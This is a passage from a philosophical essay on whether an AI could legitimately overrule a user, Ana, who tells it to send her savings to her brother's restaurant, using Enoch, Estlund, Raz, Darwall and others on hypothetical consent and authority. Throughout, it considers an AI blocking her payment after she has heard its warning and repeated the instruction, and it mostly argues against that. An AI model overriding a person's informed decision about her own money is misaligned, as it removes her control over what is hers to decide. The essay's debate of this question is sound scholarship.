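If all of these doubts can be answered, and the informed Ana is the same person as Ana, the AI can say that it judges her choice by a standard they share, her own values. Economists and theologians could not say this to the people they hoped to govern.

But if the informed Ana is Ana, then so is the woman on the phone telling the AI to send the money. Since both are Ana, identity can't give one authority over the other. The only difference between them is that one knows more and reasons better, so any authority would have to come from that. This applies within a single person the inference Estlund rejected, from knowing better to having authority.

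In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) helps explain why sharing Ana's values is not enough. He argues that paternalists wrong the person they want to help by substituting their own judgment for hers. They can do this even when they only want to stop her from defeating her own ends, because they still treat her as the inferior judge of her own affairs. Cholbi allows that a large enough benefit might outweigh the wrong, so an AI might sometimes be justified in blocking a ruinous payment. Even then, the AI would be interfering with Ana, rather than Ana restraining herself, and the interference would need justifying.

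People often overrule themselves. Ana might resolve on New Year's Day never to lend money to family, then break the resolution in February. She was thinking clearly and knew every relevant fact when she made it. The resolution was certainly her own, and she may have been right. Her sister, who heard her make it, can remind her of it but cannot have the bank stop the transfer unless Ana has given her that power.

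## Whether what a person would agree to can authorize anyone

A defender of the AI might say that Ana *would* give it the power to stop the transfer if she had the information it has, and that this is enough to authorize it. The informed Ana then only has to show what Ana would agree to, and does not have to be a second person with authority over her.

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with three cases in which people naturally appeal to it. In the first, a patient arrives unconscious at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion, which normally requires consent. It seems the doctors may go ahead because she would have agreed had she been conscious. Political philosophers similarly argue that citizens who never agreed to be governed would have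 agreed had they been rational. In a case adapted from Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who does not speak his language holds him back until an interpreter arrives, because the man would not want to cross if he knew the bridge was unsafe.

The conditions in these cases are that the person be conscious, rational and informed, respectively. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition combines the last two.

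### Consent as something a person does

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party". Ana's friend may take her car for the weekend if she tells him he can, but not if she has told him nothing. By giving permission, Ana changes what he may do, using a power that comes with owning the car.

A power has its usual effect only when someone uses it. If Ana has not lent the car, it is hard to see why it should matter that she would have if the friend had asked. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to giving a medal to someone who would have won under other conditions, or offering a thirsty person water that would have been there if things had been different.

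Ronald Dworkin made the classic statement of this point in an essay on John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract. Even if Ana would have sold her flat in March for a good enough offer, a buyer who thinks of making that offer in June has no right to take the flat without her agreement.

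### The Transitivity Argument

A different objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. The unconscious patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, fears death and has people and projects she cares about. But these already seem to be good reasons to give her blood. Enoch turns this thought, which Judith Jarvis Thomson and others had raised before, into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it goes:

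1. The doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the fact that the patient would consent.
2. The patient would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of those underlying reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

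The first line is the claim under attack, granted for the sake of argument. The second is hard to reject. Someone could hold that the patient would consent for no reason at all, but we ask what people would choose when conscious, informed or rational because people in those conditions respond better to reasons. The third line is also hard to reject, though Enoch notes a complication. A patient's motives may cause her to consent without being good reasons for consenting. "In virtue of" then means different things in the first and second lines, and the argument may fail.

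A defender could make the weaker claim that hypothetical consent is only evidence of what is right. Christians who ask what Jesus would do, for example, may think only that he would know what is right, not that his doing something would *make* it right. Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes serves as evidence in this way, but he thinks that in cases like the patient's we want it to do more than that.

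The argument is awkward for anyone who hopes that an AI can draw authority from Ana's own judgment. Suppose the informed Ana would refuse to invest because the restaurant's lease runs out in eight months. Then the lease is the reason to keep the money, and the fact that it would persuade her is not a further reason. The AI can give Ana good advice by telling her about the lease, but it gains no authority over her.

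### Why "if she were conscious" does better than "if she were rational"

Enoch accepts the argument as far as the fourth line but denies that the fifth follows. He compares it with an argument about chemistry. If biological facts depend on chemical facts, which depend on physical ones, it doesn't follow that chemistry explains nothing in biology. Solubility in water is what philosophers call multiply realizable, meaning that several different physical structures might make a substance soluble. If any of them would have had the same effect on a cell, then solubility explains what happened in the cell better than the particular structure does.

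The patient's consent might be multiply realizable too. She might agree because she fears death, enjoys life, feels a duty to her family, obeys doctors blindly or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in every case without knowing which reason is hers, the permission seems to depend on the fact that she would agree. Actual consent works the same way, since a surgeon needs the patient's signature but, within limits, does not need to know why she signed. Enoch adds that the patient and the doctor may have different reasons. Her joy in living is a reason for her to accept the blood, while the doctor's permission may come only from the fact that she would accept it.

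This removes an argument that hypothetical consent can never matter, but does not show that such consent ever does. Anyone who relies on hypothetical consent still has to show that the reasons behind it are interchangeable under the chosen condition.

"If she were conscious" seems to pass, because waking the patient would leave her motives, good or bad, unchanged. "If he were informed" also seems to pass in the bridge case, because nobody cares why the man would change his mind once he knew the danger.

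Enoch thinks the condition "if she were rational" faces a more serious problem. On one common view, being rational means responding correctly to the reasons there are. Asking what a rational citizen would agree to then already involves asking what she has good reason to agree to. We can't ignore her reasons and look only at her consent, because we used those reasons to work out what she would consent to. Enoch allows that the reply may still work if rationality means only taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are, or if all that matters is that she has some good reason, no matter which.

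The case for extrapolated volition is therefore stronger when the AI corrects for facts a person lacks than when it corrects her reasoning. If Ana has not heard about the lease, the AI can ask what she would do if she knew about it, much as the bystander does at the bridge. But if she has read the whole file, the AI might predict that she would refuse if she reasoned better, because a better reasoner would care less about her brother's pride. That prediction depends on a view about how much a brother's pride should count. Her hypothetical consent may still help authorize the AI if that view comes from her own ends, but if it comes from the AI's idea of good reasoning, the claim about what she would agree to is only the AI's judgment that she is wrong.

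### Needles, blood and salt

Even where the reply works, a defender of hypothetical consent still has to show why it matters. Enoch proposes asking why actual consent matters and then whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water fails this test because we want water to quench thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. The answer is less obvious for consent, and Enoch looks for it by varying the details of the patient's case.

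Suppose the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing transfusions. Like the first patient, she has not said anything, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be just as good for her. He isn't sure that the transfusion would be wrong, but he is sure that something counts against it that didn't in the first case. The natural explanation is that she would have refused.

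That can't be the full explanation, though. Another unconscious patient would also have refused, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat this man, but that treating the Christian Scientist remains troubling. What the two would agree to if they were rational doesn't explain the difference, since we can suppose that full rationality would remove both the fear and the faith. Later gratitude doesn't explain it either, because the Christian Scientist might be content afterward to have received the blood.

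Enoch distinguishes the two cases by how deep the refusal goes. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's work on the desires people have about their own desires. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle but may also wish he could get rid of his fear. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it. Enoch calls treating her against that commitment an "assault on her self". Fainting would remove the main obstacle to saving the anxious man, since nobody would have to hold him down, but it would not remove the Christian Scientist's commitment.

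A refusal can count even when it has nothing to do with a person's deep commitments. Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. If he tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt, she offends against his autonomy by still refusing to pass it.

Enoch concludes that "autonomy" covers two concerns. Nonalienation means living by one's deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last word on what is one's own to decide. The two usually go together, but Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that interfering with a weak-willed person may bring her life closer to her own commitments and still violate her sovereignty.

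| Case | What the person says or would say | Nonalienation | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious patient | Silent; would agree to blood | Blood fits her commitments | No present refusal to overrule |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Silent; would refuse blood | Blood violates her commitments | No present refusal to overrule |
| Conscious refuser, afraid of needles | Refuses blood | Little at stake | Blood overrules him |
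| Conscious refuser, Christian Scientist | Refuses blood | Blood violates her commitments | Blood overrules her |
| Withheld salt | Asks for salt | Nothing at stake | His daughter overrules him |
| Composer's error | Wrote a wrong note; would presumably correct it | Correction fits the music she meant to write | Correction may respect it, unless she insists on the note |

The last case, which Enoch takes from Peter Railton, shows that a little idealization is sometimes compatible with sovereignty. Someone who corrects an obvious slip in a composer's score may be carrying out her decision about how the piece should go. But if the composer insists that the note is right, nobody can change it and claim to be respecting her sovereignty, even if the change would serve her deepest musical commitments. Similarly, if Ana swaps two digits in her brother's account number, an AI that corrects them is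 doing what she decided. But once she has heard the warning and repeated the instruction, the AI cannot treat her decision to support his restaurant as another typing error.

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty. A treatment can fit a person's commitments even if no one has asked her. But if the choice is hers and she has made it, the fact that she would have chosen differently under other conditions is "neither here nor there".

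Another patient shows why the difference matters for an AI that follows people's deeper values. He is as committed a Christian Scientist as anyone, but when he faces death, his will weakens and he asks for a transfusion. An AI that considered only his deep commitments would let him die despite his request. Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should give him the transfusion, but leaves open whether the reason is the patient's sovereignty or that the doctrine is wrong and life is worth saving.

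If this patient is unconscious and would have given in, Enoch doesn't know what the doctors should do. He suspects the case falls between those of the firm believer and the patient with no such beliefs. If so, hypothetical consent has some weight of its own, apart from the commitments it usually reveals.

### A dictatorship that suits everyone

Enoch thinks that in politics we care about both kinds of autonomy, but especially about sovereignty. He grants that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in favor of a political arrangement. But he thinks a dictatorship that governed in line with those commitments, while giving the people no say, would be "still very much a dictatorship". He finds it "entirely ludicrous" to coerce someone in a political dispute and then tell her that her liberty is untouched because her own deeper commitments approve of the policy. He concludes that accounts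 that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to an AI that runs one person's life exactly as her values require but never lets her decide anything. She could still object that it makes every decision for her, even if she has little objection to the decisions themselves.

Enoch does not decide whether sovereignty matters in its own right or only because people who have the last word usually live closer to their commitments. If the second is true, a defender of the AI could argue that Ana might have little reason to want the last word when the AI keeps her life closer to her commitments than she could. Enoch's salt example suggests that sovereignty matters in its own right, because he would object to his daughter's refusal even though passing the salt does nothing for his deep commitments. One could reply that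 we value having the last word out of habit, because it usually helps, but few people would give up deciding what to eat, whom to see and how to spend their money if they were told that the habit was no longer useful.

### Reasons for Ana herself

Hypothetical consent may still make an act less wrong, even if it doesn't make the act permissible. In Enoch's example, someone might think boxing so wrong that a boxer's consent doesn't make it permissible to punch him, but still think the punch less bad than it would be without his consent. Likewise, if the AI blocks Ana's payment because she would refuse to make it if she knew more, it may wrong her less than a bank that blocks it because the bank disapproves of restaurants.

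It may also matter whose reasons are in question. As Enoch reads her, the philosopher Cynthia Stark holds that a person's hypothetical consent does not directly change how others may treat her but can change what she has reason to do. Stark adds that in politics a person's own reasons can sometimes affect how others may treat her, but Enoch is not convinced. Stark's main claim fits Ana's situation well. If learning about the lease would lead her to keep her savings, she has a reason to read that page before she sends anything. The AI can show it to her, and can even tell her, "I think you would change your mind," but she decides what to make of the reason.

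### The flight attendant and the man who refuses

Estlund's normative consent depends on whether it would be wrong for a person to refuse, rather than on what she would agree to given her own values.

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, suggests that some refusals to consent may be null, just as consent is null when someone gives it under threat. A person who wrongly refuses would then be under authority just as if she had agreed. Estlund is questioning the usual view, on which consent must meet certain standards to create authority, but a refusal blocks authority no matter how bad it is.

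Estlund's example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells Joe, a passenger, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe would be wrong not to agree. If he refuses anyway, those who think authority always requires consent must conclude that she has no authority over him because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable." Estlund finds this hard to believe and concludes that Joe is under her authority whether he agrees or not. Suppose she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks that fresh water is more urgent. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should still get the bandages, and this duty to obey even a mistaken order is the mark of authority.

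Estlund also thinks Joe can have this duty even if nobody asked him. If his refusal would have had no effect, he can't escape the duty just because he never had the chance to refuse.

But wrongful refusals are not always null. Estlund says that someone may be wrong to refuse sex to a spouse, given what the two promised each other, yet the refusal still makes sex impermissible. If you have often lent me your car and I unfairly refuse to lend you mine to go to the movies, you still may not take it. But if a roommate always refuses to let you play the stereo, at some point you may play it anyway. Estlund admits that he has no general rule for sorting these cases. He points out, though, that if a refusal of authority is null, the only result is a duty to obey, and nobody gains permission to do anything to the person who refused. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, he suggests that people have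 a weightier interest in being free from interference than in being free from obligations. He calls the explanation of this difference "an important unanswered question".

### Whether the duty needs the consent

Gopal Sreenivasan raised an objection to normative consent much like the Transitivity Argument. The facts that make it wrong for Joe to refuse, such as the injured passengers and the attendant's training, could give her authority directly, without relying on what he should have agreed to.

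In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) agrees that authority is present when those facts hold, so the dispute is about what explains it. He compares the objection to one about contracts. Suppose you may take my car only if we have a contract. It would be no objection that a simpler theory might permit you to take the car on the same facts without one. Someone would have to produce that theory, and Estlund says Sreenivasan has not. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, he adds that even if the duty to consent rests on deeper facts, it can still help explain the authority.

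Enoch thinks that normative consent is especially vulnerable to this kind of objection because its condition is moral. Like "if she were rational", the condition already includes the reasons. Frank, in *Against Normative Consent* (2016), develops the objection as a dilemma. If the moral reason behind the duty to consent already specifies what a person must do, consent is superfluous. If it leaves the details open, she can choose among several ways of meeting it, and agreeing to obey is only one of them. In Joe's case, Frank thinks the underlying duty is to help resolve the emergency. If that requires doing what the attendant says, Joe already had to do it, regardless of consent.

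Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, similarly argues that urgent cases reveal a duty to get the task done rather than a duty to consent. On this view, Joe has reason to obey only the orders that bear on the task. Estlund could reply that Joe should get the bandages even though water would be better. But passengers who stop to argue over every order will help nobody, so the emergency alone may give Joe a reason to follow a slightly mistaken one, and normative consent seems to add little. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, concludes more broadly that theories of this family lack too many of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation.

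### Whether it would be wrong to refuse an AI

Even if Estlund can answer his critics, his theory does little to support the AI's authority over Ana. Joe does wrong to refuse because injured people need his help. Ana may be foolish to turn down a system that would manage her savings better than she does, but being foolish with her own money isn't the kind of wrong that gives someone authority over her. If it were, anyone who turned down a good enough accountant would have to obey that accountant.

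It could sometimes be wrong to refuse an AI's direction. Suppose an AI is directing people out of a burning office tower and tells Ana to take the north stairs. If ignoring it would endanger others, she may have a duty to do as it says, even if the south stairs would be slightly quicker. But the AI's authority would come from the danger to other people and its ability to direct everyone at once, not from what an idealized Ana would choose. It would have the same authority over a stranger whose values it had never modeled.

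In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund distinguishes hypothetical consent based on a person's own attitudes from hypothetical consent based on a general standard of rationality or morality. To illustrate the first kind, he imagines a saxophone player who cannot be consulted. Surgery would mean losing the fingers of his left hand, but without it a disease would leave him unable to sing. The doctors should ask what he has come close enough to choosing, given what he cares about, and not simply what would be best for him. The second kind has a much weaker connection to anyone's will. Estlund calls the distinctive part of normative consent "anti-voluntarist" in one respect, because it denies moral effect to some of people's choices. So if the AI appealed to a duty to consent, it could no longer say that it was only following Ana's own judgment.

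The AI would not gain permission to block Ana's payment either. Even if she had a duty to accept its authority and her refusal were null, it would follow only that she ought to obey its instruction to keep the money. Estlund presents normative consent as a plausible basis for authority, but not for coercion or other invasive acts. The AI would need some further justification for stopping her if she disobeyed.

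### What the idealized Ana would want done about a refusal

Besides what the informed Ana would choose, we can ask what she would want done when the actual Ana refuses to choose it.

Enoch comes close to this question in two footnotes. One concerns an example from Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Since he would say yes, a simple test of hypothetical consent lets you take the book, which seems wrong. Enoch suggests it may be better to ask what the colleague's ideal advisor would recommend doing to the colleague as he actually is, including his wish to be asked.

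The other footnote applies this test to sex. Besides asking whether someone's ideal advisor would want her to have sex, we must ask whether the advisor would want it to happen *given that she has refused*. The advisor very plausibly would not, because some of our deepest commitments about sex concern who has the final say. Enoch doubts that the answer is as clear for other bodily interferences, such as transfusions.

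The answer for money probably varies from person to person. After careful reflection, one woman with a gambling problem might want someone to stop her no matter what she says at the casino, while another might decide that she would rather lose money than have a guardian. An AI that modeled only which bets each woman would regret would miss this difference.

The AI would also overstate its confidence. It is 85% sure that a better-informed Ana would refuse to invest. Suppose that if she would refuse, there is a 50% chance she would also want the AI to block the payment over Ana's actual objection, and that if she would invest, there is no chance she would want this. Then the chance that her idealized self would want the payment blocked is about 42%, so the AI would probably be acting against the judgment it claims to follow.

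This test is most useful against the AI. If the informed Ana would want the refusal respected, the AI can't justify the block by appealing to her own judgment. If she would want it overruled, that supports the block as far as nonalienation goes. But her wish to be overruled is only hypothetical, like the self-endorsement Ben-Moshe relied on, so it can't replace Ana's own say over the money.

### Ana on a plane and Ana on the phone

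In variant B, Ana has told the AI to invest and is now on a long flight, out of reach. The AI learns something about the restaurant that she doesn't know. She is more like the man on his way to the bridge than the unconscious patient, because she has made a decision but lacks a fact. The bystander holds the man only until the interpreter arrives. Similarly, if the payment can wait until Ana lands, the AI has a good case for delaying it and asking her.

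If the payment can't wait, the AI has to rely on what she would say, as doctors do in substituted judgment. It should look for what she has come close to choosing, not just for the better investment. It should also ask how far her decision reflects her lasting commitments. If she is backing the restaurant because she misread a spreadsheet, holding back the money fits those commitments. If she has put her brother first all her life, holding it back may be more like giving blood to the unconscious Christian Scientist, even if the restaurant is a terrible investment.

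In variant D, Ana is on the phone. She has heard about the lease and still wants the AI to send the money. Everything the AI knows about her deeper commitments may still be true, and it may be a good reason to ask her again whether she is sure. But her sovereignty is now at stake, and hypothetical consent cannot satisfy it. There might be other grounds for blocking the payment. Enoch leaves open whether doctors may give blood to a conscious patient who refuses it only because he fears needles. Saving his life could perhaps justify overruling him, but that justification would not rest on his consent.

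## Whether serving a person's own reasons better confers authority

Some philosophers, the best known being the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, think that authority doesn't require consent, real or hypothetical. *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006) asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. Raz's answer, the service conception, is that she comes under another's authority when obeying helps her do what she already has reason to do. Consent has only a marginal role. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) explains that, for Raz, consent can help establish an authority that almost qualifies without it, but can't create authority by itself. Because knowing better can count for a great deal on this view, it offers the strongest support for the claim that an AI could have authority over Ana.

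### The service conception

Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board should mainly consider reasons the members already have, such as their interest in a well-run club.

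Raz's normal justification thesis describes the usual way to show that one party has authority over another. The subject must be likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepts the other party's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. The reasons don't include the directives themselves. Raz says "normal" because he doesn't think that meeting this test is always necessary or always sufficient.

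Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive is a reason to act that replaces some of the subject's other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. A member who would love a water slide shouldn't weigh her fun against the board's ban, because the board has already taken it into account. She may still think about the slide, but she may not act on the reasons the ban has replaced, even when the board has made a mistake.

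Raz later added the independence condition, which says that an authority can bind people only on matters where it is "better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself".

### Why Ana's AI looks like a model authority

Governments meet these conditions only roughly, because they make rules for millions of people at once. An AI that serves only Ana can base each instruction on her circumstances, as the dependence thesis requires. It can also meet the normal justification thesis on some subjects and not others. Raz says a pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the law on which drugs are safe, though she should defer to it on other matters. Similarly, if Ana is a chef, the AI might have authority over her tax return but not her cooking.

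The AI might even do better than a government on pre-emption. Placani complains that people often can't tell which of their reasons a rule has replaced and which still count. An AI could give Ana a list of the reasons it has replaced. If the list includes the lease and the likely return but not a promise she made to her brother, she knows the promise still counts.

The philosophers Daniel Star and Candice Delmas think that a good enough guide would have authority over another adult. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (2011), they imagine a teacher who knows everything about what is best for her student, and a student with good grounds for accepting that she does. They suggest that we resist giving anyone authority over another adult's good mainly because we usually know so little about it. Since this teacher does know, they think the student really ought to follow her. An AI with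 a perfect model of Ana would be in much the same position.

However, an AI could perfectly model what Ana would choose and still misunderstand her reasons. As Kirby explains, Raz treats reasons as facts that hold whatever anyone believes, and thinks they all derive from what is good. If her informed self would make a bad choice, her reasons in Raz's sense would favor a different one.

### Insulin, a vocation and a brother's restaurant

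Suppose Ana had diabetes and the AI calculated her insulin doses. Picking the number of units herself would not make her life better, so the independence condition gives her no reason to resist the AI's figure.

A choice of career is different. Raz holds that people are "part creators of their own moral world", because they make some things valuable for themselves by committing to them. The AI may correctly predict that Ana would be more successful as a notary than as a cellist. But if she becomes a notary because the AI told her to, she hasn't made the commitment that gives a vocation much of its value. This is even clearer with religion, since someone who joins a church on an AI's orders misses much of the point of joining.

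The condition can also apply differently to two people under the same rule. Placani notes that a club member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide about them, while for another member making that decision might be an important exercise of autonomy.

In variant D, where the AI blocks the payment after Ana has heard its warning, her decision is partly like the insulin dose and partly like the career. The AI may well know better than she does how much eight months on a lease is worth, but whether to risk three quarters of her savings for her brother depends on what kind of sister she wants to be. When the AI instructs her to keep the money, it answers both questions.

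Viehoff describes an expert who answers only the first kind. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board, who can't perform the resuscitation himself, tells another passenger how to do it. She should follow his orders because she has a duty to try to save the patient. If she had no such duty, his orders wouldn't create one. An AI with the doctor's kind of authority could tell Ana how to invest safely if she intends to, but couldn't settle whether safety matters more to her than her brother does.

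So the independence condition probably prevents the AI from having authority in variant D. But it protects Ana less firmly than Enoch's idea of sovereignty, which gives her the last word because the decision is hers. For Raz, deciding for oneself is one valuable thing among others, and enough harm could outweigh it. If Ana were about to lose her home as well as her savings, a follower of Raz might say that avoiding the mistake mattered more than deciding for herself.

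Raz concedes that the two values can be impossible to compare, and that "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". If so, a more powerful AI couldn't settle the question, because there would be no fact for it to discover. Where there is an answer, it may favor Ana. Star and Delmas point out that their all-knowing teacher would very often know that the student should make his own mistakes, and in those cases she would be correct to tell him to decide for himself.

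### An expert nobody has to obey

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that someone could meet Raz's normal justification thesis and still have no authority. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) discusses his counterexample, which is close to Ana's case. Darwall has reasons to provide for his retirement, apart from anything he owes to other people. He would serve those reasons best by simply following a financial expert's directives, and he has no sufficient reason not to. He stipulates that he would do better still if he treated her as entitled to give him orders and not only advice. The expert seems to meet Raz's thesis, yet she has no right to his obedience.

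Darwall has a reason to defer to the expert, but no duty to obey her. If he ignores her, he is imprudent, and his friends may tell him so. But he hasn't wronged her, and she can't demand that he explain himself. In Darwall's view, authority includes this standing to hold people to account, and the benefits of obeying can't create it. He also gives the example of an alarm clock that plays a recording telling him to get out of bed. He might be better off treating the recording as an order, but the clock has no authority over him.

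Raz agrees that the financial expert has no authority over what Darwall does, but denies that she meets his own test. She has epistemic authority, meaning her opinion gives Darwall a reason to *believe* something. If she names a pension fund and he believes her, he then knows which fund to choose, so she no longer knows better than he does what he should do.

McBride finds two principles behind this reply:

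1. If the instruction leaves both parties knowing equally well what the subject should do on some point, the instructor doesn't meet the normal justification thesis on that point.
2. The instructor has authority on a point only if the subject is able to know that the instructor knows better.

Traffic law passes both tests. When a legislator tells everyone to drive on the right, her instruction itself gives drivers a reason to keep right, because other drivers will follow it too. She isn't reporting an expert discovery that the right is better.

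Raz's defense of his theory counts against the claim that Ana's AI has authority over her. The second principle denies the AI authority unless she can know that it understands her affairs better than she does. But if she can know this, she can learn from the AI what to do, which makes it an excellent adviser rather than an authority. Even its instruction about her insulin dose is advice, because once the AI has told her to take four units, she knows that four is the right dose.

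Ana might be able to see that the AI knows better but stubbornly refuse to believe it. The AI would still know something that she doesn't, and might still meet Raz's test for authority. But it would be strange if a financial adviser gained authority over a client whenever the client stopped listening.

Star and Delmas defend Raz with two cases. In one, you hire a life coach to collect accurate information about you, and the coach then gives you a life-changing directive. In the other, a stranger has collected the same information without your knowledge and gives you the same directive. Many people would say only the coach could have authority. Darwall could explain this by your agreement with the coach. Star and Delmas offer another explanation, that you have good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger.

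To test their explanation, suppose the stranger earns your trust by proving over several years that his information about you is perfect. If trust was all he lacked, he should now have authority over you, but most people would still think he has none. The agreement seems to matter in its own right.

Star, who wrote the part of the article that develops the idea, prefers a minimal concept of authority that doesn't require standing to blame or make demands. The AI could easily have authority in that sense. But the article also suggests that an alarm clock could have it, so it isn't what Estlund meant when he asked what makes someone boss.

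### Giving great weight to a better judge

Raz's critics also doubt that an expert's word should replace a person's own judgment. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, Himma (2007) argues from self-interest. A patient who follows her doctor's advice loses something valuable if she stops acting on her own assessment. If she can get the benefit of the advice by giving it great weight, it is prudent to do that and keep the decision for herself. Himma allows two clear exceptions. She might be right to let the doctor's word replace her judgment if she knows that the doctor is infallible and sincere, or that she herself is hopeless at judging such things.

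Raz had considered a similar compromise and rejected it. Suppose Ana treats the AI's reasons as 20 percent stronger than they look to her. She makes mistakes at the AI's rate when this leads her to agree with it, but at her old, higher rate when she still disagrees.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose Ana and the AI each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about her money. Ana gets 70 right and the AI gets 90. They disagree on 30 questions, and the AI is right on 25 of those. If Ana always defers, she gets 90 right. If she overrules the AI on the 12 disagreements where she feels surest, and her confidence is unrelated to who is right, she can expect to be right on 2 and wrong on 10, which lowers her expected score to 82.

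But Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information. Suppose she overrules the AI on only 6 questions, where she has information that it lacks, and is right about 4 of them. She then scores 92, which is more than she would score by always deferring.

Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls this kind of knowledge "accidental expertise". His example is a strict but reasonable travel ban during a pandemic. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, just across a district boundary, and isn't getting proper care. She is no expert on pandemics, but she can see that the boundary has to fall somewhere and that the reasons for it have little to do with her visit. Nobody could have listed such cases in advance, so she can't know where the law's authority over her ends without thinking about the case. But the pre-emption thesis is supposed to spare her that thinking.

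Raz allows people to disobey when a mistake is so clear that they needn't deliberate about it. Quigley replies that many mistakes only make an instruction look suspicious, and that the sensible response to a suspicious instruction is to think it over.

Quigley therefore recommends a habit of obedience. A commuter, for example, takes the same road every morning without deliberating, but once something unusual interrupts the habit, such as news of construction work, she may consider every reason she has. Quigley argues that, by Raz's own standard, this habit serves people better than treating instructions as pre-emptive, because it lets them catch some of the mistakes.

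Quigley writes about laws, which have to be simple enough for everyone to use. An AI that serves one person can make much finer distinctions, so it would make fewer mistakes of the pandemic kind. But Ana will still sometimes know things it doesn't, such as what her brother said to her in the kitchen last night. She could reasonably let the AI pay her bills and rebalance her pension without checking each instruction. If it told her to refuse her brother 60,000 euros, though, she would have unusually good reason to stop and think. She may then decide that she doesn't know enough and had better do what the AI says. In that case she would be taking advice after considering everything, and she would have been free to decide otherwise.

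### What Ana would have to know about the AI

Viehoff accepts that expertise can be a basis for authority, but only because obeying an expert compensates for a person's own unreliability. Obeying the AI is pointless for Ana if she is as bad at telling whether it is reliable as she is at judging restaurants. Viehoff's identifiability condition therefore requires her to be better at identifying a good guide than at answering the question herself, and by enough to make up for the guide's errors.

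He also sets a convergence condition, which requires most members of a political community to have reason to obey the same expert. He thinks that claims to rule by expertise usually fail because people with different moral views will reliably identify different experts. This objection doesn't apply to a personal AI, because Ana and her neighbor can each have their own. The AI therefore avoids half of the problem that defeats the claim of Plato's philosophers to rule.

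The remaining half is harder on some subjects than others. As Viehoff points out, a person who can't make shoes can still tell whether a shoe fits. With insulin, Ana can check the AI against her blood sugar. She has no such independent check on moral judgment, because she can assess someone's past moral judgments only by her own considered view. The same seems true of how much her brother should matter to her.

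Ana could still gather some evidence by recording her disagreements with the AI and how often she later comes to agree with it. Viehoff suggests that if I often disagree with you at first but agree once I have had time to think, I have reason to trust you when I am in a hurry. So if Ana often came to agree with the AI, her record would support following it under time pressure. The record would give much less support for following it in variant D, where she has already had time to think and still disagrees.

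Raz himself accepts a related requirement, the knowability condition: "to exist authorities must be knowable", because someone who can't form reliable beliefs about who has authority will obey the right people only by luck. So Ana must be able to tell that the AI serves her reasons before it can bind her. She needn't be certain or understand how it works, as long as a reasonable inquiry would show that it serves her reasons. The more important the matter, the more thorough the inquiry should be. Figures on how often such systems correctly predict people's choices would help her, though a correct prediction of her choice might still be a poor guide to her reasons.

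Placani doubts that people can meet the knowability condition, for three reasons. One is that Ana can learn from the normal justification thesis only that she will do better if she acts *as if* the AI had authority. That gives her a reason to adopt this as a working assumption, but no evidence that it is true. Raz could answer that, on his theory, an authority just is something people do better to treat as binding, so Ana has nothing further to believe. This answer works only for those who already accept his theory, and Darwall's example of the financial expert is a reason to doubt that theory.

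Ana may also be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it herself. Raz concedes that this comparison sometimes has no answer, so she can't always know whether the AI meets the independence condition.

Placani also objects that Raz never properly explains "right reason", the standard by which subjects are supposed to do better. An AI's designers could try to fill the gap by saying that Ana's reasons are whatever she would care about if fully informed. That would make the standard more definite, but it would also bring back the doubts about whether such a fully informed version of Ana exists and why her judgment should be final.

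### What a follower of Raz can accept

Raz's reply to Darwall does allow for some cases in which the AI could have authority. Besides coordination, he mentions cases in which an authority draws a line where reason leaves the boundary vague. Ana has reason to save something every month, and no reason to save exactly 400 euros instead of 420, but she may save nothing until somebody picks a figure. If the AI picks 400, it hasn't told her anything she could have known before, and its instruction might bind her. But an AI that had never modeled her values could pick a figure just as well, since even a better-informed Ana would have no preference between 400 and 420.

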